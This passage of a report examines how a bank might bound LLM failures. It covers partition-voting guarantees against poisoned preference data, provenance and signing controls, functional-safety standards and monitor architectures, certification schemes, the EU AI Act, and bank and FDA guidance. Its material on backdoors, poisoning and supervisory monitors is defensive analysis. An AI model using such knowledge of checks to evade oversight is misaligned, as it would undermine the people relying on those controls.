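Guarantees for ordinary text were much weaker. When the researchers divided human preference data among 20 versions of a model, the standard voting method guaranteed on average only about the first six tokens of an answer against one poisoned example, and less than one token against nine. A better voting rule extended the guarantee against one poisoned example to about eight tokens. Voting was more effective against actual attacks than these guarantees imply. In one test where the attacker had manipulated 10% of the preference data, voting reduced the attack's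 success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%.

All these guarantees cover only the data used after pre-training. Every version starts from the same pre-trained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect all 500 votes. A bank could use the original method for a small fraud classifier that it trains entirely on its own data, but not for the LLM it uses to write to customers.

### What a deployer can establish

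A bank can still check where data and models came from, and whether anyone has changed them since. Natanzi and Tang recommend data provenance records, signed datasets and model files, and lists of approved sources for retrieval.

| Control | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance record | Where the data came from and who handled it, if the record is accurate | Whether the source was truthful |
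| Signed dataset | That the data has not changed since someone signed it | Whether it was already poisoned, and whether the model learned from it |
| Signed model | That the files are the ones the developer signed | Whether training planted a backdoor |
| Supplier attestation | That the supplier made a statement it can be held to | Whether the statement is true |
| Controlled write access | That only authorised people or programs can change the retrieval store | Whether the documents they approve are correct |

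A digital signature lets the bank check that a file is identical to the one signed by the holder of a secret key. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers planted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights, while preserving its performance on other biomedical tasks. A signature check would detect such a change only if it was made after the developer signed the files. A bank that rents a model never receives the files, so it has to rely on the supplier to make this check.

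A signed dataset and a signed model do not show that the model was trained on that dataset. Someone could confirm that it was by repeating the training and getting identical weights, but for a large model only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power.

A supplier's attestation is most useful when it states facts that an auditor can check, such as the sources of the training data and whether it includes customers' conversations. A statement that the supplier found no backdoors is only as reliable as the search it conducted. An attestation can also help the bank recover its losses, but it does not make a backdoor less likely. The payment caps still apply if the model has been poisoned.

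The retrieval store is the one entry point that the bank controls completely. The bank can require two employees to approve each document, have software sign the approved version, and check the signature every time the assistant retrieves a passage. Its guarantee might read: "Every passage the assistant retrieves from the bank's store comes from a document that two authorised employees approved, and nobody has changed it since." This assumes that the signing key is secure and that the search software can read only the signed documents. Customers' uploads and notes from past conversations have to stay outside the store.

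The employees can still approve a price list with a wrong fee, or miss an instruction hidden in a supplier's brochure. If the bank finds such a document, it can delete the file the same day and use its logs to identify every customer whose answer drew on it. If the bank learns of a backdoor in the model's weights, there is no file to delete, so it has to switch to another model or wait for the supplier to train a new one.

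## What current standards certify

A supplier may hold several certificates and still be unable to show that its model is free of backdoors. Depending on the scheme, a certificate covers the supplier's organisation, a finished product or a single function. None of the main standards and schemes sets a maximum failure rate for a general-purpose LLM. Functional-safety standards do set numerical limits, but the way they treat software is hard to extend to an LLM.

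### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure happens when a component wears out or breaks. Nobody can predict when one valve will stick, but records of thousands of similar valves give a usable rate. For a single device that acts only on demand, engineers often use the approximation

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ · T / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed, and T is the time between inspections. The formula divides by two because a hidden fault has been there for half the interval on average. A valve that sticks once in 100 years and gets a yearly inspection will fail on about 0.5% of demands, which is within SIL 2. Inspecting it every six months halves the figure.

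IEC 61508 defines a systematic failure as one with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the procedures or the documentation can remove. The technical report *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) repeats this definition. Software failures are systematic because programs do not wear out. A fault in a program is present in every copy, so a spare copy fails on the same input.

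An LLM's errors are systematic in this sense even though it samples tokens at random. If the bank's assistant quotes the wrong overdraft fee 5% of the time, the cause lies in the weights, the prompt or the documents, and every copy shares it. The bank can estimate this error rate by sampling answers, but inspecting the assistant more often will not halve the rate the way more frequent inspection does for the valve.

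IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of IEC 61508's software part, accepts that there is generally no way to quantify the probability of systematic failures. Developers therefore follow prescribed methods for the software, such as coding standards, static analysis and module tests, rather than calculating its failure rate. They apply these methods more rigorously at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). If they meet every requirement in the standard, they may claim that the safety function achieves its numerical target. The failure rate claimed for a SIL 2 function thus combines a calculated rate for the hardware with a convention about the software. The draft bases its requirements for systematic faults on industry's experience and judgement, gained mostly from conventional programs.

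Aviation also treats software levels and failure rates as separate. DO-178C, the aircraft software standard that the FAA accepts, has five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. Higher levels require software to meet more objectives and undergo more independent checking. Developing software to Level A does not establish its failure rate, and engineers may not use the level to assign one in the aircraft's safety calculation.

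Some of these methods are not meaningful for an LLM. At Level A, developers must show that their tests exercise every decision in the code and that each condition in a decision can independently change its outcome. A single question to an LLM runs nearly all the code that generates text, because the same calculations produce every token. The tests could quickly reach full coverage without revealing anything about what the model has learned.

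### TR 5469 and AI near a safety function

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024 as non-binding guidance. The Bureau of Indian Standards also published the full text as an Indian standard, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). TR 5469 sorts AI by how well existing methods can deal with it and by how close it comes to a safety function.

Developers can build and review Class I technology with existing functional-safety standards. These standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can reduce the risk sufficiently. No suitable methods were known for Class III when the report came out. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, while the trained network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. An LLM that answers open-ended questions probably belongs in Class III, because nobody can specify in advance a correct answer to every question.

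The usage levels run from A1 to D. The bank's payment monitor protects money and not people, but it makes a convenient illustration.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, able to make automated decisions | An LLM decides which payments to stop |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | An LLM diagnoses faults in the monitor |
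| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the system; in B1 the resulting function can make automated decisions | An LLM helps to write or test the monitor's code |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | An LLM changes how many requests the monitor has to handle |
| D | Outside and separated, so that it cannot affect the function | An LLM proposes payments, and the monitor's limits hold whatever it sends |

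The report offers a recognised route for Class III technology only at level D, where existing safety methods apply to the function surrounding the AI. This is the functional-safety equivalent of enforcing limits outside the model.

Suppose a timing fault in the monitor lets through one bad payment in 100,000 requests. At 1,000 requests a day, one bad payment gets through every 100 days. If a manipulated model sends 100,000 requests a day, about one gets through each day. The AI therefore affects the protection, which puts the arrangement at level C. To reach level D, where the model has no influence, the bank would have to remove the fault or at least cap the number of requests.

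TR 5469 describes several architectures for keeping an AI-controlled system safe. In one, a monitor checks for abnormal inputs or outputs and switches to a simpler backup, which may simply turn the power off. The monitor can itself use AI, but then the developers have to justify its independence from the system it monitors. For the bank, the backup could be a fixed message followed by a transfer to a member of staff.

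Another architecture is a supervision function, which confines the AI to a safe range of actions. For a moving machine, this requires control theory, because a vehicle at the edge of its safe range cannot stop at once, so the supervisor has to act earlier. Payments are easier to supervise because the monitor can refuse each one before it happens. The report also warns against limits so tight that the AI merely copies the limiter. For example, if the bank's monitor allowed only payments that customers had already scheduled, the assistant would have nothing useful to do.

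Developers can also have several models vote, preferably models built by different teams with different training data and labelling rules. A person can supervise too, but this sometimes adds risk. In the report's example, a driver who does not know that the road is icy cannot see why the car is going so slowly and takes over.

For systems whose performance developers can describe only statistically, the report concludes that "no hard upper bound for error rate is obtained", but that developers can determine a confidence interval for a given distribution of inputs if the test data are similar enough to real use. This is consistent with the mathematics of testing. Developers may use such statistics when they justify Class II and Class III technology, but the report does not set the error rate they must show.

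### The standards that will follow

TR 5469 is becoming a set of requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The British Standards Institution (BSI) justifies the project on the grounds that general functional-safety standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. According to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for non-AI functions that keep an AI system safe, and for AI used as a development tool. Developers will use Part 1 with an existing functional-safety standard. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance that also covers how security threats can affect safety. Part 3 contains examples, and the vote and comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC project listing.

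The next edition of IEC 61508 will refer to this series. The vote on its Part 1 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 2010 edition remained the published one. A draft scope of Part 1 that BSI released for comment includes Class I software, and Class II software if developers also meet the requirements of TS 22440. It omits Class III software, but the 2025 draft of Part 3 lists Class III alongside Class II. It is not yet clear which wording the published texts will keep. In either case, the new edition will cover AI only by referring to other documents.

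Two notes in the draft of Part 1 should make buyers wary of SIL labels. Under the first, a part of a safety function cannot receive a final SIL, so a language model cannot be rated "SIL 2" on its own. Under the second, the hardware that runs the software can meet a SIL whatever the software's class, so a supplier could truthfully advertise SIL-rated processors for a model whose failures nobody has bounded.

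### Certificates for organisations

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified against. It covers the company's management system. The company has to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside auditor then checks that the system exists and that staff follow it.

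The company decides how much risk to accept. One bank could tolerate wrong fees in 0.1% of conversations and another in 5%, and both could earn the certificate if each had followed its own process and could justify its decision. The certificate also covers the organisation only within a stated scope, so a buyer has to check that the scope includes the team that runs the product.

Standards for certifying AI systems themselves are at an earlier stage. DIN's *Information technology* (2026) is the German edition of the draft ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for people who design certification schemes for them. Its public enquiry ran until 3 November 2026.

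### Security standards

EN 304 223, from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to end of life. Its 13 principles cover areas such as threat assessment, access control, the origin of data and models, testing and monitoring. An assessor can check whether a supplier has these measures in place, but the standard sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

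The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing overlays, which are selections from its general catalogue of security controls adapted to particular kinds of AI. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses, including LLM assistants and single or multiple agents. The name changed in October 2026, after an executive order required US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST had hoped to issue a first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year (which began in October 2025). A year later, its page offered a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) circulated in January, but no draft for LLMs. NIST says organisations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as they like, so the overlays will guide a bank's security team but won't certify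 anything.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit group, publishes a list of the ten main risks for LLM applications. The 2025 edition puts prompt injection first and also includes data and model poisoning, excessive agency (more access or freedom than the task needs) and misinformation. OWASP doubts that there is a foolproof way to prevent prompt injection. The list helps a bank check that its testers have not missed an obvious threat, but OWASP issues no certificate to support a supplier's claim to be "OWASP compliant".

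### Schemes that test the product

NIST is also drafting a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Verification checks a system against its specification, and validation checks whether it suits its intended use. The 2026 draft follows a 2025 outline that covered choosing what to test and how to measure it. NIST intends the draft as a starting point for standards bodies, so nobody can be certified against it yet. A common method would at least make two suppliers' results easier to compare.

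On 14 October 2026 BSI launched a service much closer to what a bank needs. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that the service tests the finished application, including the customer's own data, prompts, retrieval system and guardrails. The tests can cover answer correctness, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality. Customers receive an independent evaluation of strengths and areas for improvement.

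BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* invites companies to "prove" that their LLM can be trusted, and promises tests against defined, measurable criteria. It does not publish a failure limit, a minimum number of tests or a confidence level, which determine how much assurance a result provides. If an assistant answered 490 of 500 questions correctly, the assessment report could give its accuracy as 98%, but the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be about 3.4%. A bank that commissions the assessment can ask for this bound and for questions drawn from its own logs. The service could then supply most of the evidence for a statistical guarantee.

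BSI launched two other schemes on the same day. One uses NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894 to assess how well a supplier manages the risks of a particular AI product. It leads to a certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust, whereas the performance tests lead to a report. The other is a pilot for high-risk biometric systems. It serves only as preparation for formal assessment until BSI becomes a notified body, an organisation that an EU member state has authorised to carry out such assessments.

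AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for them. It combines an audit of the controls at the company seeking certification with third-party technical tests, which that company must repeat at least every three months. The tests cover hallucinations, unsafe tool calls and resistance to attack. Regular testing suits a product that changes often, and an insurer has a financial reason to care about real losses. But the insurer also earns money from selling cover, and a pass does not correspond to a single failure rate across certified products.

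Germany has several schemes of its own. Its Federal Office for Information Security (also abbreviated BSI) publishes the *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4), which auditors use to examine areas including a cloud service's robustness, performance, reliability and data quality. The same office released a draft of a broader audit framework in July 2026, with comments open until the end of August, according to usd AG's *A5* (2026). usd AG's *New BSI Criteria Catalogues* describes a catalogue for finance that combines audits with technical security tests, and reports that such audits have begun. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announced a voluntary quality standard and a testing portal for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold.

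### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The provider must state the system's level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, its security measures must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model fail.

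The Act does not set a numerical threshold for "appropriate". Article 9 comes closest, because it requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds suited to the system's purpose and defined beforehand. A provider could choose a failure-rate limit of 1% or 5% and would have to defend the choice. If it also stated the confidence level, the mix of inputs and the system version, the result would be very close to a bounded failure guarantee.

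These duties apply only to systems with high-risk uses, not to LLMs as such. Annex III of the Act lists many of these uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients. The bank's fee assistant is not on the list, but Article 15 would apply if the bank used the same LLM to decide who gets a loan. The EU has postponed the requirements for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For most of these systems, including those for credit scoring, providers assess conformity themselves.

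Harmonised standards are supposed to turn the Act's general wording into something engineers can follow. A provider that complies with one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence otherwise. The presumption begins only when the European Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal.

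In July 2026 BSI published the British edition of one such standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) describes it as providing a presumption of conformity with the Act. A provider should check that the standard's reference has been published in the Official Journal before relying on this. Even then, the presumption would cover the provider's quality management and not the accuracy of its product. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing separate standards relevant to Article 15, on accuracy and robustness and on cybersecurity.

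### Looking for a numerical limit

The table compares the standards and schemes as they stood in late 2026.

| Standard or scheme | What it assesses | Evidence | Failure limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | A safety function | Calculated rates for hardware, prescribed methods for software | Yes, for the whole function | 2010 edition published, third edition close to completion |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Reviews, traceability and test coverage | No | In use |
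| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI in or near a safety function | None required | No | Published guidance |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | AI in or near a safety function | Part 1 will set requirements | Not settled | In draft |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation | Policies, risk assessments and audits | No | In use, with certificates |
| EN 18286 | A provider's quality management | Documented procedures and records | No | Published |
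| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security of AI models and systems | Security measures over the whole life cycle | No | Published |
| NIST overlays | Security controls around AI | Controls that the user selects | No | No LLM draft by October 2026 |
| OWASP list | Nothing; it lists risks | None | No | 2025 edition |
| NIST's TEVV draft | Test methods | Test plans and results | None in the 2025 outline | In draft |
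| BSI's LLM assessment | A finished application | Independent tests | None published | Launched October 2026 |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and its supplier | Audit and repeated tests | No common limit | In use |
| AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk system | Technical documentation and declared accuracy | The provider sets its own | Annex III duties from 2 December 2027 |

IEC 61508 is the only entry in the table that sets its own numerical limits, and an LLM cannot meet them by itself because a SIL applies to a complete safety function. None of the published standards in the table therefore sets a numerical failure limit for a general LLM. This is less certain for draft standards and for private schemes, which can change their pass marks faster than an international committee can change a standard.

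A universal limit would make little sense, because both the failure rate and the harm from a failure depend on the use. The main gap is that most of these schemes let a supplier pass without stating any limit for the use it is selling. The AI Act's thresholds will partly close this gap for high-risk systems once they apply.

### Coverage of the four failure classes

| Failure class | Where it is covered | What a pass leaves open |
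|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | OWASP list, ETSI EN 304 223, AIUC-1, Article 15 | Whether an attacker who adapts to the defences will succeed |
| Hallucination | BSI's LLM assessment, AIUC-1, Article 15 | The failure rate on the deployer's own mix of questions |
| Non-determinism | Article 15, through consistent performance | How much answers to the same question vary |
| Data poisoning | OWASP list, ETSI EN 304 223, Article 15 | Whether the model already contains a backdoor |

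Non-determinism gets the least attention. Article 15 requires consistent performance over a system's life, which mainly concerns gradual change. BSI's description of its LLM tests does not mention repeating the same question. TR 5469 states that many AI systems are deterministic once trained, but an LLM on a busy server often is not, even at temperature zero.

Against data poisoning, the standards mostly require records and access controls. These are worth having, since only 28% of business leaders in BSI's research knew which data sources went into training or deploying their AI models. TR 5469 also suggests removing parts of a network that stay inactive on clean inputs, which may disable some hidden behaviour. None of these measures limits what a backdoor can do.

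Functional-safety standards largely leave defence against attackers to other standards. The draft of IEC 61508's Part 1 requires developers to consider malicious actions when they analyse hazards, but refers them to security standards for countermeasures. A safety integrity level (SIL) target is therefore not evidence that a system resists prompt injection.

### The case for process certification

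Certificates without numbers can still be useful. A sponsored article by the training company QA, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, calls ISO/IEC 42001, ETSI EN 304 223 and the AI Act necessary baselines, but says they do not resolve how to test and monitor systems in real conditions. It warns that companies that apply them badly produce documents without understanding their systems any better. QA sells training in this field, but the table supports the article's view.

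Process requirements do have advantages. Testing is impractical for demonstrating very low failure rates, and aviation has relied on disciplined development for decades with a good safety record. Keeping a numerical guarantee valid also depends largely on processes such as retesting after changes and passing customers' complaints to the testers. An auditor can check these processes once for a whole organisation, whereas testers have to measure the failure rate again for each product and use.

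The weak point is inferring a low failure rate from a good process. IEC 61508 allows this inference for conventional software because engineers have long experience of which methods prevent which faults. Even then, the inference can fail if the requirements are wrong. For example, the flight-control software involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 behaved as its designers specified. For an LLM, TR 5469 notes that there may be no specification and that test coverage is limited, so developers can follow every procedure and still not know how often the model will fail.

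Unlike the LLM, the bank's payment monitor is conventional software with a written specification. IEC 61508 is mainly about harm to people and the environment, but the bank can use its methods for the monitor. Evidence that the bank followed them would support the £200 cap much better than any certificate for the LLM.

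## What sector regulators ask for

Most certificates are voluntary, but banks have to satisfy their supervisors, and medical device makers have to satisfy a regulator before they can sell their products. Neither group currently has to show that an LLM's failure rate is below a stated limit. US bank regulators have left LLMs out of their main guidance on models, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is still asking how it should assess them. Aviation and nuclear regulators use numerical targets for safety functions, but nobody knows how to show that an LLM meets such targets.

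### US bank guidance without LLMs

Three agencies supervise most US banks: the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). On 17 April 2026 they replaced the guidance on model risk that banks had used since 2011. Model risk is the risk of harm from a model that is wrong or misused. The new guidance covers development, validation, monitoring, governance and vendors' products. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

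The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Software that only follows fixed rules does not count. The guidance covers neither main part of the bank's assistant, because the LLM is generative AI and the payment monitor only applies rules. It does cover a conventional classifier that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent.

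A bank could still use the guidance's methods on its assistant. One method, outcomes analysis, compares a model's outputs with what turned out to be correct, much as the bank does when it checks quoted fees against its price list. Another, a review of conceptual soundness, assesses whether a model's theory and design suit its purpose. This review is much harder for an LLM because no theory explains why a particular set of weights produces a particular fee.

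The guidance is not binding, even for the models it covers. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), non-compliance alone will not lead to supervisory criticism, and the guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* notes that the agencies can still act on violations of law and on unsafe practices caused by poor model risk management.

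In April the agencies also promised to issue "in the near future" a joint request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. As of late November 2026, they do not appear to have issued it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a separate request that the FDIC did publish. That request mentions agentic AI but is about how the FDIC should examine banks' information technology in general.

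In the meantime, banks that use LLMs still have to follow consumer protection law, operate safely and soundly, and manage their suppliers. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported in June, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were relying on these existing rules and asking banks whether they had "kill switches". Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that by October examiners were also asking what limits banks place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and whether auditors can trace their decisions. The bank could answer most of these questions with its assistant's payment caps and logs.

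### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for the examiners who inspect banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The title is the term that US agencies now use for AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls the framework the first AI-specific one from a federal bank regulator.

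The main principle is that controls can become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts (OCC, 2026). Examiners can sort uses into four tiers based on seven factors, which Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists as the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well people can explain its outputs, and its provenance. There is no compulsory scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*.

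The OCC puts real-time credit decisions in the top tier and agent-initiated customer communications in the second. An examiner might therefore place the bank's assistant in a high tier before considering its payment tool.

The OCC's framework mentions all four failure classes. Its examples of hallucination include false statements about fees, rates, account status and policies. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC suggests safeguards such as limiting what the system may tell customers and verifying statements where errors would matter more. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* lists prompt injection and data poisoning among the cybersecurity threats. On non-determinism, Steptoe reports that a single round of validation may not be enough when outputs vary or a supplier changes the model.

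The OCC also suggests that banks state a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested rather than as a general capability description". The rule that the assistant may pay only approved payees, up to £200 a day per account, would meet this standard, but a promise that it "handles payments responsibly" would not. Mayer Brown adds that examiners may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. If the bank approved its assistant only for questions about fees, a correct answer about mortgages could count as a failure.

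This would help a bank define the failure event in a bounded failure guarantee. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes other elements of the framework that would help with the rest of the guarantee, such as a fresh assessment after a material change and monitoring that covers rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The framework sets no maximum failure rate or confidence level. A bank would naturally set its own limit in its risk appetite, the amount of risk its board is willing to accept. The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI, but a board could add "wrong fees in no more than 0.1% of conversations" to its existing limits on operational risk.

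Even then, the bank would need to do more than estimate the rate. The OCC suggests that after an AI error, a bank identify every affected customer, assess the harm to each and have someone independent verify that this work is complete. A random sample can show that about 1,000 of a million conversations contained a wrong fee, but not which ones. Reviewing all million conversations at five minutes each would take about 83,000 hours. A bank whose software can compare every fee in its logs with the price list would find most of the errors in far less time.

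The framework describes for examiners what a bank "may" or "could" do. It creates no enforceable standard, and banks do not have to assess themselves against it. Its influence will depend on the questions examiners choose to ask.

### Models from outside suppliers

Most banks get their LLMs from outside suppliers, so the rules on suppliers matter at least as much as those on models. On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed replacing their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management. They have since extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance stays in effect until the agencies adopt a final version.

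Under the banking agencies' proposal, a bank would judge each third-party relationship by the magnitude and likelihood of possible harm. National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) explains that heightened oversight would apply only where the possible harm is both serious and materially likely. That likelihood is hard to judge for an LLM. Testing a sample of fee questions can put an upper bound on the likelihood that the model states a wrong fee, but no sample gives the likelihood that it contains a backdoor. A bank could classify an LLM supplier as low risk only because it has no evidence either way.

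The agencies would also make accepting residual risk a separate part of supplier management. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) quotes their complaint that the old guidance implied "an impossible goal of risk elimination". National Law Review's *Proposed Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) points out that some risk may remain because a bank lacks the bargaining power to change a contract. This is realistic, since a small bank cannot make a large AI developer disclose its training data but can at least record that it has accepted the risk.

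The bank would still be liable for whatever a supplier does when it performs regulated banking activities for the bank, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Many assistants run on a model that the software company selling them rents from another company. Under the proposal, a bank would not have to oversee a subcontractor just because its supplier uses one. The bank would rely on the software company to manage the model's developer, even though the weights, and any backdoor in them, come from that developer.

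### British and international approaches

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) uses a wider definition of a model. Its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024, includes methods with qualitative inputs or outputs, so a bank has much less reason to treat an LLM's text as out of scope. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The PRA expects these banks to keep an inventory of models, classify them by risk, validate them independently and hold vendors' models to the same standards as their own. A named senior manager is accountable for the whole system. SS1/23 leaves each bank to decide how much error is acceptable in each model.

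The US financial-services AI risk framework of February 2026 is far more detailed. It has 230 control objectives, each describing what a control should achieve, such as detecting a change in a model's performance. The framework is voluntary. Its length helps a bank find gaps, but the number of objectives a bank has met does not measure how often its assistant is wrong.

The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of market regulators, has a toolkit for supervisors of firms that use AI. IOSCO has no power over firms, so a national regulator would have to set any binding limit on failures.

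### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper does not specify what evidence manufacturers should submit, and it leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority for the approaches it discusses. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions for the public. Comments closed on 19 October, and a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the consultation would inform future guidance.

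The FDA is seeking a new approach to generative devices because methods for evaluating software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit them, according to a passage quoted by DHInsights. The agency suggests sorting a device's functions by two kinds of risk.

The assessment considers how independently a function acts and the harm that a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a scale of independence that runs from information that does not direct anyone to act, through information that does and then supervised action, to fully autonomous action. A health risk score is near the lower end, and prescribing a drug without review is at the top. Wilson Sonsini (2026) stresses that the assessment is specific to each function, so a hospital product that both summarises records and suggests doses would have two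 ratings.

Neither scale measures how often the device is wrong. The rate of harm depends on that as well:

rate of harm = error rate × share of errors that nobody catches × share of uncaught errors that cause harm

Suppose a device suggests a wrong dose for 1% of patients, doctors catch 80% of these errors, and 10% of the uncaught errors harm the patient. The device then harms 0.02% of patients. If it acts without review, it harms 0.1%, five times as many. The independence scale reflects the share of errors that doctors catch, and the consequence scale reflects the share of uncaught errors that cause harm. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), functions for patients may need stronger controls because patients may catch fewer errors than doctors do.

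### Competency assessment

The FDA (2026) suggests a competency assessment for devices, inspired by the training of physicians. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) describes two stages. The manufacturer first tests the device on benchmarks outside the clinic, much as a medical student sits examinations, and then confirms the results in a clinical setting.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes several options for the second stage. The device could run within a hospital's workflow without affecting anyone's care, clinicians could judge its outputs, or the manufacturer could run a prospective study, which follows patients from the start. The FDA does not think every device needs a prospective study, and asks how manufacturers should justify their choice.

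The paper also asks whether independent organisations could run benchmarks, maintain the test data or judge the answers. This would address a weakness of manufacturers' own testing, which is that they can tune a device to questions they have already seen. But the paper sets no expectations about evidence, so it gives manufacturers no pass mark to rely on.

Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. But more errors could then occur before monitoring produces any results. If doctors use a device on 10,000 patients in that time, an error-free test on 299 cases is consistent with about 100 errors among them, and an error-free test on 2,995 cases is consistent with about ten.

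Monitoring may also miss most errors. If a device makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases and doctors notice and report only one in 20, there will be five reports, and the device will appear to fail in 0.05% of cases instead of 1%. Monitoring can replace testing before release only if someone checks a random sample of outputs, whether or not anyone has complained about them.

Many of these devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company developed. Katten reports that manufacturers may need to monitor this model as well as their own. The FDA also asks about device master files for foundation models. A supplier can use such a file to give the FDA confidential information, which a device maker can cite without seeing. A foundation model's developer could therefore describe the model's training data and tests once for all the devices that depend on it. The FDA would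 then learn more about the model than a bank would under the proposed US bank guidance, but it still could not rule out a backdoor by inspection.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) treats an LLM as a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. The device rules therefore cover a diagnostic tool built on an LLM, but usually not a general chatbot built on the same model. The MHRA's AI Airlock programme lets manufacturers try out ways of testing AI devices, and in September 2025 the agency set up a national commission to advise on new rules. Neither the programme nor the commission sets a failure limit for LLMs.

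### How far a model resembles a clinician

The comparison with physicians has some merit. Examiners judge candidates for a medical licence by what they do, not by inspecting their brains, and junior doctors work under supervision before they treat patients alone. An examiner can learn about as little from a model's weights as from a doctor's brain, so it makes sense to assess the model's behaviour and increase its independence gradually.

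Examinations work for doctors partly because a person who answers hard questions correctly can usually answer similar ones. This is less safe to assume for an LLM, because its accuracy can depend heavily on the format of a question and the questions may have been in its training data.

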